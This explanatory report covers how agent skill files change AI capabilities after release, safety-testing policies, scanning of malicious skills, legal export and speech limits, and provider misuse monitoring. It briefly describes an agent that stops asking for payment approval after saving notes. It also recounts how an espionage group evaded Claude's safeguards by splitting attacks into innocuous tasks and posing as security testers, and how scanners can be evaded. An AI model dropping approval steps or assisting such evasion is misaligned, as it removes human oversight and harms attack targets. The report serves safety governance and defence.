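A tester could put a skill file before the test text and measure perplexity again. This would show whether the file helped the model predict that text, but not whether an agent could use the file to do the job, which may take a hundred commands and several corrections. The tester would also need a suitable file for every ability of concern.

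Any measure m(θ) that depends only on the weights θ gives the same value to two systems with the same weights, even if one has a scaffold that doubles the number of tasks it can complete. A limit on what systems can do would have to use p(θ, s), the model's success rate in a particular scaffold s, and someone would have to decide which scaffolds to test.

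## Can testing before release account for files that do not exist yet?

Testing before release can only roughly account for skill files written later. Testers can give a model every good file that exists on the day of the test, but they have to guess how much files written in the following months will add to its capabilities. A developer can leave a safety margin for those gains and test again after release. If a later test reveals a danger, the developer can restrict a hosted model but cannot recall published weights.

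### The elicitation gap

Developers test new models for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and base the release decision partly on the results. A test shows only what the testers managed to draw out of the model, a process researchers call elicitation. The elicitation gap is the difference between the testers' best score and the best score anyone can get from the same model.

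Let E be the testers' score. A(t) is again the best score possible with the scaffolds available at time t, now counted in months after release. Then

gap = A(t) − E = [A(0) − E] + [A(t) − A(0)].

The first bracket is what the testers missed, although the means to find it already existed. More thorough testing can shrink it. The second is what people have added since, so nobody can measure it on the day of release.

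Suppose that a model becomes dangerous once it can solve 60% of a certain test. The numbers are invented.

| Month | Event | Best available score |
|---|---|---|
| January | The developer measures 42% and releases the model, overlooking a better harness | 46% |
| March | Someone publishes a skill file for a similar but harmless task | 51% |
| June | A new harness preserves more of the agent's earlier work | 57% |
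| September | An automatic optimiser improves the skill file | 64% |

The model crosses the danger level in September with the same weights it had in January. The testers could have found only 4 points of the 22-point gap before release.

How dangerous a gap is depends on the ability involved, not only on the gap's size. Goemans and colleagues call the expected harm of failing to elicit an ability its "overhang cost". This harm would be tiny for spreadsheet work but could be enormous for weapons development.

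### Testing harder before release

The simplest remedy is to test with the best scaffold available. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the safety policies of twelve companies and finds that seven include a commitment to draw out a model's full capabilities. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) is one of the most explicit. OpenAI intends to test with "the best presently-available scaffolds", the most capable system settings and a version of the model that almost never refuses.

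Finding the best scaffold takes work, because a scaffold that suits one model or task may be poor for another. Testers can also overlook basic methods. Anthropic's history of its safety policy (2026) includes an October 2024 self-review, which found that some evaluations had not let the model reason step by step, or make several attempts and keep the best. Anthropic thought it unlikely that this had hidden much capability, and began tracking such omissions.

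Testers could also run an automatic optimiser such as SkillOpt on the dangerous task itself. In a few days, this would do some of the trial and error that outsiders would do after release, though only for abilities that a program can score.

Goemans and colleagues note that developers, who cannot try everything, increasingly ask what an actor with given resources could elicit in a given time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which the company replaced in February 2026, took this approach. Testers had to consider the scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompting that a realistic attacker could use. The model also had to be unlikely to reach a danger threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". Anthropic counted a technique as widely accessible if a moderately resourced group could use it without confidential information or a lot of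 custom infrastructure.

This gives testers a definite budget, but it can be too small for capabilities distributed as text. If a specialist team spends a year on a harness and then publishes it, an attacker with a free weekend can use it. The budget should therefore reflect what the most capable likely publisher could produce. The attacker's own resources matter mainly for methods that their inventors keep secret.

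Fine-tuning can stand in for scaffolds that nobody has built yet. If a modest amount of extra training brings out an ability, the ability was probably latent, and a future skill file might bring it out too. Microsoft's policy includes fine-tuning a model on the capability being tested. Anthropic's 2025 policy set a lower minimum of training the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse less often, which removes obstacles without making the model better at the dangerous task.

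Fine-tuning a model as a substitute for testing future files can overstate or understate the danger. It may teach the model something that no short text could, which makes the model look too dangerous. But it cannot supply a fact that will first appear in a future file, such as an unpublished laboratory method. Testers may also stop training too early. Training Gemma-4-31B to repair software took far more practice runs than building a harness with the same effect, so a tester with a fixed fine-tuning budget could have missed a gain that a harness later produced.

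### How large a margin?

A developer can also leave a safety margin, like the buffer that Davidson and colleagues proposed. The margin has to cover what the testers missed and what outsiders will add before the developer can respond:

margin = u + r × (T + d),

where u is the number of points the testers probably missed, r is the expected gain per month, T is the number of months until the next test, and d is the time needed to run that test and act on it.

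In the invented timeline, u was 4 points, and the best available score then rose by 18 points in eight months, or 2.25 a month. With six months between tests and one month to respond, the margin should have been 4 + 2.25 × 7, or about 20 points. Protective measures would have started at a score of 40%, and the model would have needed them on the day of its release. But the developer could not have known the rate in January. If it had expected one point a month, it would have chosen a margin of 11 points and released the model without protection.

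Anthropic ran into this problem. Its first policy, from 2023, called for a sixfold buffer in effective compute, a measure similar to the compute-equivalent gain. In its 2024 self-review, the company found that its evaluations in one field had not been designed to establish that buffer, and that it could not predict the buffer with confidence using its techniques. It dropped the fixed figure that October. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to determine a precise buffer.

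Better forecasts would help, and they seem most feasible for gains from extra computation. If a model solves 30% of a test in one attempt, 36% in ten and 42% in a hundred, and the trend holds, it will solve about 48% in a thousand. Goemans and colleagues consider scaffolds less suited to extrapolation, and an unwritten skill file has no earlier results to extrapolate from. Researchers can measure typical gains from past files, but on SkillsBench these gains varied too much between tasks to predict the next file's gain. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that safety decisions cannot yet rest on forecasts.

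OpenAI partly avoids choosing a number by changing the burden of proof. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026, treats a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model may do in real use. OpenAI has sometimes counted a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, then an upcoming model.

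This approach catches more of the dangerous models, but it becomes less selective as models improve. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. If developers cannot rule out the danger for any leading model, the test no longer helps them tell those models apart.

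### Watching what outsiders publish

Developers don't have to predict all new scaffolds if they notice them soon after publication. Goemans and colleagues suggest following agent leaderboards such as GAIA and Cybench, and also GitHub, Reddit, X and research papers. When someone finds a better technique, developers would test their released models with it. Companies could also share what they know about what malicious users are trying.

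Public skill files are easy to collect, but there are too many to test. Testing just 100 promising files on 40 dangerous tasks, three times each, would take 12,000 runs, more than SkillsBench used in total. Choosing which files to test is also difficult, because a file written for a harmless job may contain the step an attacker needs. Nobody can find the files that a criminal group or a government keeps to itself.

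Leaderboards reduce the work by showing which general methods bring large gains. They would have drawn attention to the harnesses that raised scores on ARC-AGI-3, for example. They are less useful for a narrow file about one laboratory procedure, which would probably never appear on a general benchmark.

### When developers have to test again

Scheduled tests take place whether or not anyone notices a particular file. If a model is equally likely to cross the danger level at any time between two tests, testing every six months will reveal the crossing three months late on average. In the invented timeline, a test in July would find 57%, and the next, in January, would come four months after the crossing. With a test every three months, the developer would find out in October.

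However, testing more often may make each test worse. Anthropic lengthened its testing interval from three months to six in October 2024 because its teams were spending their time on frequent evaluations instead of more thorough ones. It had also finished one round three days late to improve elicitation. In the formula, a shorter T can increase u.

Chance can also put a model's score on the wrong side of the danger level. Suppose that level is 60% and each test has a 95% margin of error of ten points either side. A model whose true score is 64% would have about a 22% chance of scoring below the level, and one whose true score is 57% would have about a 28% chance of scoring above it. A developer therefore needs larger tests near the danger level, or a rule that counts an uncertain result as a crossing.

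The other approach is to retest a model once it has improved by a set amount. Anthropic's 2025 policy combined the two approaches. A new or existing model needed a comprehensive assessment if its effective compute had grown fourfold since the last assessment, or if six months' worth of "finetuning and other capability elicitation methods" had accumulated. The second condition explicitly included better prompting and agent scaffolding. Anthropic measured these improvements in calendar time because it had no metric for them.

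The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its signatories agree to elicit a model's abilities with "at least state-of-the-art techniques", including scaffolds and tools. They also agree to run lighter tests at chosen trigger points after release.

| Policy | Scaffolds during testing | Occasion for a new assessment |
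|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 (replaced) | what a realistic attacker could use | fourfold effective compute, or six months of new elicitation methods |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | no specific rule | a Risk Report on all public models every three to six months |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | the best available | a "new or updated deployment" that might reach a new threshold |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | "appropriate scaffolding and other augmentations" | a later version with meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance |
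| EU code, July 2025 | state of the art | when the safety justification is "materially undermined", and at least every six months for a company's most capable models |

The most important case is when someone outside the company publishes a powerful file for a model that its developer has not changed. Anthropic's 2025 policy would have led to a new assessment after six months. The EU code also covers this case if the company has reasonable grounds to think the file undermines its safety argument. Microsoft's policy addresses the case most directly, because it requires a check at least every six months on progress in "post-training capability enhancements, including fine-tuning and tooling".

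The wording of the other policies fits this case less well. A stranger's file is neither a new deployment by OpenAI nor a new version of a Google model. OpenAI does record the foreseeable conditions under which its safety argument might fail, and could list a better scaffold among them. Anthropic's current policy requires each Risk Report to include evaluation results for every public model, but does not require rerunning the tests with new scaffolds.

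Older and smaller models need attention too, because a new file may push one of them over a fixed danger level. But Google DeepMind's September 2025 commitment to reassess a model ends when the company deploys a more capable one, and the EU's six-month rule covers only a company's most capable models. Google DeepMind (2025) offers some protection by applying safeguards before a model reaches a critical threshold, and in April 2026 the company added "tracked" capability levels in some fields.

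A commitment to test again also matters little if the company does nothing about a bad result. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed the same twelve companies for the organisation SaferAI. They note that better scaffolding can make new safeguards necessary even when the model stays the same. But most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, so outsiders could not predict what a company would do after crossing a threshold. The median company scored 17% on risk analysis and evaluation, but that category covers much more than scaffolds, so the score does not show how well companies handle skill files written later.

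California's law may discourage more precise promises. Stelling and colleagues note that a company can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework. A company can clearly break a promise to test every three months, but it can hardly break a promise to test "as appropriate".

### Agents that write their own files

The system can change even if no outsider publishes anything. Some harnesses let an agent save notes or skills after a task and read them before the next one. The longer such an agent runs, the less it resembles the one the developer tested.

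Suppose the river office's agent starts in January with the seven rules in its skill file. By August it has saved 30 notes, including a better way to recognise a moved gauge. Another office installed the same product but has different stations, so its agent has different notes. The developer tested only an agent with no notes.

Goemans and colleagues discuss a related problem, continual learning, in which a model's weights typically change during use. They warn that a model could drift into unsafe behaviour if a malicious user poisons its data or if it accidentally loses its safety training. Saved notes do not change the weights but can have similar effects. An agent might record that its user always approves payments and stop asking for approval, or it might copy a harmful instruction from a web page into its notes. But people can read and delete notes, which they cannot do with what a model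 has learned in its weights.

The notes an agent saves don't necessarily make it more capable. SkillOpt can reject edits that don't help, but an office agent seldom gets a reliable score for its work, so it may save bad advice as readily as good.

Even if notes do not improve agents on average, some agents may end up much more capable than the one tested. Suppose 10,000 agents each start with a score of 42%, and their notes shift the scores at random, with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the shifts follow a normal distribution, the best agent should score about 61%. A single agent above the danger level might do no harm, but its owner could publish its notes for anyone to copy.

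Before release, testers could have an agent do several hundred ordinary tasks and then run the dangerous-capability tests with the notes it has saved. This would show how an agent's capabilities typically drift as it saves notes, but not what an agent learns in a specialised laboratory. A system provider could also limit how much an agent saves, or test it again once its notes reach a certain size. The EU code allows such a rule, because signatories can define trigger points by a model's "affordances", meaning the tools and access it has. California's reporting duty fits less well, since it applies to new models and "substantially modified" versions, and notes do not modify the model.

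### What a late discovery can still change

When a repeat test shows that a hosted model has crossed the danger level, its provider can restrict or withdraw it. Anthropic's 2025 policy listed blocking some responses, switching to a weaker model for one subject and making automated monitoring more sensitive. If such measures were not enough, Anthropic would replace the model with one below the danger level. In the invented timeline, a developer that measured 64% in October could block dangerous requests within days without affecting other uses, but users with the skill file could still take it to another company's model.

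Once a model's weights are published, the same test would come too late to control access. The developer could still warn governments and potential targets, and it could withhold the weights of its next model. A developer could also offer a model as a hosted service for some months before publishing the weights, so that outsiders build scaffolds for it while the developer can still decide to keep the weights private.

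The margin formula sets a demanding standard for publishing a model. Developers cannot regain control of a published model by testing it again, so T has to cover the whole period in which the model could do harm. At 2.25 points a month, two years of gains would add 54 points, and almost no model would qualify for release. Gains for a single model probably slow down long before that, because the model's own ability limits them.

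Stronger open-weight models may also appear within months, after which the older model adds little extra danger. A developer could therefore argue that its margin only has to last until then. But Stelling and colleagues warn that companies that measure their risk against competitors' models could all lower their standards together.

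## Can the spread of the files themselves be restricted?

Restrictions can make a skill file harder to find and install, but they can rarely recall copies that people already have. They work best against files that attack their own users, because a warned user will want to delete the file. People will want to keep a file that works as advertised and provides a dangerous ability. Withholding such a file is realistic mainly when few people know what it contains.

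| Restriction | Who acts | What they can see | Once a copy exists elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry rules and removal | the registry's operator | files listed there and reports from users | the copy still works |
| Scanning | registries, security companies, users | text and scripts, but seldom the user's purpose | its holder can skip the scan |
| Signing and records of origin | the publisher signs, the user checks | whether the file has changed since signing | the copy works without its signature |
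| Restraint in publishing | the author | the contents, before anyone else | it is too late |
| Bans and licences | governments and courts | mainly what people publish or report | they can punish some holders, but not delete every copy |

### Files that attack their users and files that serve them

Suppose someone copies the river office's folder, adds a line to the spike script so that it also sends passwords to a stranger, and publishes the result. The people who install it are the victims, so they share the registry's interest in getting rid of it.

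A file that helps an agent break into other people's computers may contain nothing that harms its user. The user benefits at other people's expense, so if a registry removes the file, the user has a reason to look for another copy. A warning label may even suggest that the file works.

Most scanning targets traps. Wu, Li and Liu (2026), in *Trust No Skill*, describe a scanner from the security company Palo Alto Networks that compares what a skill declares with what it does. In the accompanying paper, *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills* (2026), they define the undeclared part as

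U(s) = A(s) \ D(s),

where D(s) is the set of capabilities that skill s declares and A(s) is the set found in its code and instructions. The altered river folder declares that it reads files and runs a program. It also reads passwords and sends data over the network, so those two capabilities end up in U(s).

U(s) can be empty even for an openly dangerous file. The scanner recognises 29 capabilities, such as network access and reading credentials, but none describes what the work is about. Instructions for a dangerous laboratory procedure could therefore look as harmless to the scanner as instructions for cleaning river data.

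### What surveys of published skills found

In early 2026, Wu, Li and Liu ran their scanner on 49,943 skills from ClawHub, the public registry for the open-source agent OpenClaw, and found at least one mismatch in 80.0% of them. They attributed 81.1% of the mismatches they classified to developers' oversight, such as missing documentation or a permission that the skill never used, and 18.9% to hostile intent.

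They also predicted that 2,490 skills (5.0%) contained a multi-stage attack, typically one that reads a secret and then sends it out. Another 16.8% had a simpler mismatch that looked hostile.

The 18.9% is a share of mismatches, not of skills. The 80.0% counts skill names and excludes mismatches that fit no group. Counting every skill separately and including those mismatches gives 91.0%, according to a footnote in the paper. The 5.0% are candidates for review, and nobody ran them to confirm an attack. Palo Alto Networks also sells protection against such attacks.

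Other surveys report very different rates. Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces, ESET Warns* (2026) reports that the security company ESET analysed about 900,000 skills and classed around 25,000 as suspicious and more than 3,000 as malicious. According to *SkillProbe* (2026), *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) covered 31,132 skills from two marketplaces and found at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of them.

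A skill can be vulnerable without being malicious. *Technical Report* (2026), a study of threats from skills, found no evidence of malicious behaviour among popular skills on skills.sh, but up to 9% of them had weaknesses that an attacker could exploit, such as careless handling of passwords.

| Survey | Skills covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 49,943 on ClawHub | 5.0% with a predicted multi-stage attack |
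| ESET, reported by Expert Insights | about 900,000 | 2.8% suspicious, 0.3% malicious |
| *Agent Skills in the Wild* | 31,132 on two marketplaces | 26.1% with a vulnerability |
| *Technical Report* | all of ClawHub | up to 10.9% with a critical finding |
| *Context Matters* | three marketplaces | reported as suspicious: 46.8% on ClawHub, 23% on skills.sh, 6% on SkillsDirectory |

Jiang and colleagues describe a campaign called ClawHavoc, in which nearly 1,200 malicious skills entered a major marketplace and stole passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency wallets. The categories in the table cover dangers like these, to the user or the user's agent, so they provide no estimate of how many published files give people a dangerous ability.

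Scanners are also unreliable at the job they were built for. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) compared three scanners on 61,990 ClawHub skills. Of the 24,148 skills that at least one scanner flagged, all three flagged only 446. Two human reviewers examined 180 cases from a pool of 276 that could be reproduced exactly. The best scanner, which uses a language model, caught 61% of the cases that the reviewers thought needed attention, and the other two caught 22% and 25%. The reviewers would have flagged about 24% of the cases that no scanner had flagged.

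The reviewers flagged anything that deserved a closer look, so many of the missed cases may not be malicious. The pool was also small compared with the registry. Still, the results suggest that a clean scan is weak evidence of safety. People can also write files to pass a review, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that someone who had studied their method could evade it.

Human review of the flagged skills would be feasible. At ten minutes each, the 24,148 skills would take one person about two years. But the number of listings on ClawHub nearly doubled in 91 days, from 33,399 to 65,175, and 78% of those had neither a star nor a comment from a user. Reviewers would have to keep up with that growth and would get little help from users.

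### What a registry can remove

Some registries have rules against files that work as advertised but serve a harmful purpose. OpenClaw's *Acceptable Usage* bans listings for taking over accounts, bypassing security, committing fraud and secretly monitoring people. ClawHub can hide or delete a listing, block downloads and ban the publisher. The policy has no specific entry for biological or chemical weapons, though its general ban on content whose main purpose is abuse might cover them.

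Users can report listings, and publishers can appeal bans, according to OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety*. Reports should work well for scams, because victims complain, but they are less likely to catch dangerous files, because satisfied users have no reason to report them.

Anthropic reviews submissions to its directory before and after listing them. Skills there must not help anyone violate the company's usage policy, contain hidden instructions, or tell Claude to fetch its instructions from elsewhere while it works. Without the last rule, an author could get a harmless text approved and later change what Claude reads. But a skill is just a folder, so people can install it without using any directory.

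On skills.sh, a skill flagged as malicious disappears from search results and the leaderboard. Vercel's *Automated security audits now available for skills.sh* explains that anyone who goes directly to the skill's page sees a warning before installing it. This protects people who come across a malicious file by accident, but it hardly hinders someone who wants the file and already has its address.

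Delisting a skill from skills.sh leaves the original in place, usually on GitHub. GitHub can remove the original, which would break every listing that depends on it, but it does not check skills in advance. When GitHub (2026) introduced a command for installing skills, it warned that they were unverified and might contain hidden instructions or malicious scripts.

Deleting the original file doesn't remove copies of it. *Skills are infrastructure, and a new open-source artifact class* (2026), from George Washington University's open-source office (GW OSPO), mentions a scientific-writing skill with more than a hundred forks, which are copies under other accounts. On ClawHub, the median listing had 515 downloads. Some of those may be repeat downloads, but taking down even an ordinary listing could leave hundreds of copies in use.

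The public GitHub repository that held ClawHub's skill files became inaccessible between March and June 2026, but Xiong and Zhang had already copied it and continued to use their copy. Deletion is common. When *Agent Skills in the Wild* collected its data in December 2025, two months after skill files appeared, 17.3% of the skills it found on marketplaces had source repositories that no longer existed.

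A registry can block new uploads of a banned file by comparing hashes, which are short codes calculated from a file's contents. Changing one character produces a different hash, so this check catches only exact copies. Similarity detectors such as the one Zhu and colleagues built could find many lightly edited versions. They would be less likely to catch the same method written in new words, and they can't scan private copies.

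### Signatures and records of origin

A signature lets a user check that nobody has changed a file since its publisher signed it. NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills* describes one such system.

1. The publisher calculates a hash of every file in the folder.
2. The publisher signs the hashes with a private key.
3. After downloading the folder, the user calculates the hashes again and checks them against the signature with a public certificate.

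If someone changes the limit in the river office's script from 0.5 metres to 5, the script's hash changes and the check fails. But the check would pass if the office had signed a script with the wrong limit in the first place. As NVIDIA points out, signing does not prove that a skill is safe, so NVIDIA's *A Trust Pipeline for Agent Skills* puts scanning and a test with real agents before signing. NVIDIA also notes that many registries can identify who uploaded a skill, but far fewer let users verify the file itself after downloading it.

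GitHub's installer writes a skill's repository, version and hash into the header of SKILL.md, so the record stays with the file when someone copies it. Users can also pin a skill to one version, and publishers can make their releases unchangeable. This helps against an attacker who takes over a trusted skill and quietly changes it.

Neither signing a file nor recording its origin stops a dangerous file from spreading. An agent can follow an unsigned SKILL.md, and anyone can delete the origin record with a text editor. Signing can tie a file to a publisher that wants to be known, such as NVIDIA, but someone spreading a dangerous method can stay anonymous.

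### Restraint before publication

Only the author can stop a file from spreading before the first copy is shared. Security researchers already have a norm of reporting a new vulnerability to the software's maker and waiting, often for 90 days, before publishing details. The same delay would suit a skill file that shows an agent how to exploit the vulnerability, because the file becomes less dangerous as users install the fix.

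Governments have tried stronger restraint in biology. In December 2011, a US advisory board recommended that two journals omit some methods from papers on making H5N1 flu spread between mammals. In March 2012 it supported publishing revised versions, and both papers appeared that year. The Dutch government also required one of the researchers to obtain an export licence before submitting the revised paper, and granted the licence.

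In that case, editors and an advisory board could read the papers before publication. The author of a skill file can publish it within a minute of finishing it, with no editor involved. A laboratory could add a similar review before releasing its files. It could also publish a file's score but share the file only with people it has checked.

Restraint becomes less reliable as more people are able to write the file. If n people could each publish it independently with probability p, the chance that at least one does is

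P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 5%, the chance is 14% for three people and 92% for fifty. If a strong norm cut p to 1%, the chance for fifty people would still be about 40%. Automatic optimisers such as SkillOpt increase n because they let non-experts find a procedure, as long as a program can score the attempts.

### Speech protection in the United States

A US law against publishing skill files would have to satisfy the First Amendment. The closest precedents come from disputes over encryption. When Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, wanted to publish an encryption program, the government required him to get a licence. In *Bernstein v. US Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of appeals judges held that the program's source code was protected expression and that the licensing system was unconstitutional, partly because it gave officials too much discretion. The court withdrew the opinion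 when it agreed to rehear the case, so the opinion is influential but not binding.

In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court also held that the First Amendment protects source code, but it did not decide whether the export rules were lawful. The government can regulate what code does, but it must show that the regulation serves a substantial interest and does not burden speech much more than necessary.

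A skill file has at least as good a claim to protection as those programs, since most of it is prose that people can read. It is also much easier to regard as speech than model weights, whose status Vagle considers unclear. A requirement to get approval before publishing a skill file would therefore probably be hard to defend. However, an agent can act on the file without any human reading it, and a court might be more open to a narrow rule about what agents do with it.

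Speech protection has limits. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech, but upheld an order against posting it because the order targeted the program's function. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), another court let a lawsuit proceed against the publisher of a manual for contract killers. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it intended to help criminals.

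Congress has also made it a crime to share instructions for explosives or weapons of mass destruction with the intent that someone use them in a violent federal crime, or knowing that the recipient plans to do so. This law could apply to a skill file as it does to a pamphlet. But prosecutors would have to prove what the author intended or knew, which is hard when the file was uploaded anonymously and meant for everyone.

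### Export rules on know-how

US export rules cover technical information as well as goods, but they generally exclude unclassified information that is available to the public without restrictions on sharing it further. Posting information on an open website is enough to qualify, so a company might need a licence to send one foreign customer an unpublished skill file about a controlled technology, but not to post the same file publicly.

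One exception is a 2020 rule under which the Commerce Department still controls files posted online that are ready for a machine to use in making a gun. A government could try to write a similar exception for instructions that are ready for an agent to carry out. Its scope would be harder to define than the gun rule's, because the effect of a skill file depends on which model reads it.

The US encryption controls of the 1990s show how hard it is to contain text. The United States required licences to export strong encryption software but treated printed source code more leniently. Supporters of the encryption program PGP printed its code in books and shipped them to Europe, where volunteers scanned the pages and rebuilt the program. A typical SKILL.md would fill about two pages, so copying it this way would take much less work.

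The controls had more effect on companies. Browser makers offered weaker encryption abroad. The government relaxed the rules in 2000, but in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could still force some websites to use the weaker encryption. A similar control on skill files would probably change what large companies build into their products but not stop individuals from exchanging the text.

Export controls on intrusion software are the closest parallel to restrictions on security skills. In 2013, the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinates export controls, extended them to products that create, deliver or control such software, and to the technology for developing it. When the United States proposed its own version in 2015, security researchers objected that they might need a licence to report a flaw to a foreign company. The Arrangement exempted vulnerability disclosure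 and incident response in 2017. US rules that took effect in 2022 allow many of these exports without a licence, but not if the exporter has reason to know that someone will use the product on a system without the system owner's permission.

Under these rules, an unpublished skill file with detailed instructions for developing intrusion software might count as controlled technology. Sending it to a software maker to report a flaw would probably be exempt, and a publicly posted version would normally fall outside the rules. The exemptions depend on the purpose and the recipient, which a regulator can't learn from the file.

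Requiring a licence for every skill file would be impractical even without these legal limits. Reviewing each of the 1.88 million different SKILL.md texts on GitHub for ten minutes would take about 156 years of full-time work, not including any tests on an agent.

Private law can help with leaks. A company can sue an employee who gives away its confidential files, and it can ask a registry to remove a copy that infringes its copyright. ClawHub staff review such requests by hand, according to OpenClaw. However, copyright protects the wording of a skill file, not the procedure it describes, so anyone may rewrite the steps in their own words.

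### China's draft controls

On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would prohibit the export of 14 technologies and restrict the export of the other 26. The prohibited exports would include core technologies of AI agents that serve national defence, key information infrastructure or core government work. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry described the revision as routine and not directed at any country.

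Beijing's draft rules on AI exports distinguish between transferring a technology and providing access to it. They cover deploying restricted models abroad but not using them through an API, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). They also exempt technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports.

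Under this approach, a SKILL.md that helps run a Chinese defence agent could count as the agent's core technology, though it is unclear whether the ministry would treat an instruction file that way. A company could keep an ordinary skill file on its own servers and let foreign customers use the agent without giving them the file. A file already public would be exempt, even if it were more useful than many secret ones.

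The exemption makes the first release decisive, much as in the United States. But Chinese officials have more freedom to require a licence before that release, because authors there would be unlikely to defeat the requirement on free-speech grounds. Some transfers have required advance registration since the day the draft appeared, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026). The ministry could use registration to learn what companies plan to export, but not to learn about a file that someone posts anonymously.

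### When defenders need the same file

Security skills are hard to restrict because attackers and defenders often need the same instructions. *Demystifying Agent Tradecraft* (Hopper, 2026) introduced an open-source library from the security firm SpecterOps, with skills for security research and attack techniques. Such skills can help a company test its own network but might also help a criminal attack it.

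Existing rules try to separate malicious from defensive security work by whether it is authorised. Anthropic prohibits using Claude to compromise computer systems maliciously, but supports searching for vulnerabilities with the system owner's consent. ClawHub accepts defensive tools if their listings present them as intended for authorised review. Authorisation is a reasonable standard for behaviour but a weak one for files, because an author can write "for authorised testing only" at the top and the steps will work just as well without permission.

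The case for publishing is strongest when many defenders could not write the file themselves but can act quickly on its results. A small company that finds a flaw in its own website may be able to fix it the same day. The case is weaker when the fix takes much longer than the attack. A hospital may have to wait months for an update to a medical device, and a new vaccine usually takes even longer.

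The value of withholding a file also depends heavily on what attackers could do without it. If they already have a similar one, withholding it mainly hurts defenders. If it would save them a year of work, a delay is valuable even though someone will eventually publish an equivalent.

### Which files could be held back?

The best candidates contain knowledge that only a few people have and that others could not easily rediscover.

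| File | Can anyone hold it back? |
|---|---|
| Classified or unpublished method for making a weapon | Yes, while the few people who know it keep it secret |
| Instructions for exploiting a flaw that has no fix yet | For weeks or months, until a fix is available |
| Private procedure that took costly experiments to develop | Yes, until someone leaks it or repeats the work |
| General guide to finding software flaws, written from public sources | Hardly, because many people could write another |
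| Any file that people have already copied from a public registry | No, though registries can make it harder to find |

Governments already have the power to restrict the spread of classified information, and putting a secret into a SKILL.md does not make it legal to share. But this power depends on keeping the number of copies small. In 1979, the US government persuaded a court to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. It dropped the case about six months later, after a newspaper had printed similar information.

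A laboratory can decide whether a file is worth withholding by having a model write its own version from public sources. If that version provides most of the original's uplift, other people could probably write one too. If it doesn't, the original may contain something scarce, and the laboratory should treat it as confidential from the first draft.

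## Where else can oversight act?

Oversight can also act when someone uses a skill file. The company that runs the model sees the most, because it receives both the file's text and the agent's commands. Cloud companies, makers of AI products and employers each see part of the activity and can set limits. None of them can watch a person who runs an open-weight model on private hardware. The most dependable protection against that person is at the target. For instance, a DNA supplier can refuse a dangerous order, and a software maker can fix its program's flaws before an attack.

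### What the model provider can see

The provider of a hosted model can screen each request, including any skill file in it, and refuse the request immediately. The provider can also look for patterns across an account's activity, which takes longer but can reveal a plan whose separate steps look harmless.

The Chinese state-sponsored group that built a scaffold around Claude Code in 2025 exploited the weakness of checking requests one at a time. Its scaffold split the attacks into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate alone. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group also told Claude that its members worked for security firms and were testing defences. Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

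Anthropic noticed the group in mid-September 2025, when sustained activity triggered its detection systems. At peak times the group made several requests per second, far more than a person could. Anthropic spent ten days working out the extent of the campaign and banned accounts as it found them. The group had targeted about 30 organisations and broken into a handful.

Anthropic does not give the date of the group's first request, so the full delay is unknown. The group had time to launch its campaign, and some intrusions succeeded, so monitoring limited the harm but did not prevent it. Anthropic could also see only what the group did with Claude, so it would have missed any step that used another company's model.

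*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) compares the group with other accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity, 832 in all. The group used 30 known attack techniques. The median account used 16, but dozens of medium-risk accounts used about as many as the group. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, conclude that the scaffold set the group apart because it let Claude chain the techniques together with little human help. A detector that only counted suspicious techniques would have ranked the group far too low. The study covers only accounts that Anthropic caught, so it can't show how many others escaped notice.

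Providers could use skill files to detect misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an espionage group, which the company links to Russia, that had automated its phishing so thoroughly that the human operator mainly stepped in to edit Claude Code skills. After banning such an account, a provider could search other accounts for near copies of its files. The search would also turn up legitimate security testers, because public attack frameworks now offer much of the same scaffolding.

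Banned users often come back under other names. Anthropic says Alibaba used nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to distil Claude, and switched to a second set when Anthropic banned the first. One political hacker ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen API keys, the passwords that programs use to reach a model. The activity appeared to come from the paying customers who owned the keys.

Users can also move to a provider with weaker checks. According to Anthropic, the Chinese developer Zhipu gave up trying to extract cyber abilities from Fable because its safeguards spoiled the results. Zhipu's staff then turned to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, which they judged less well protected.

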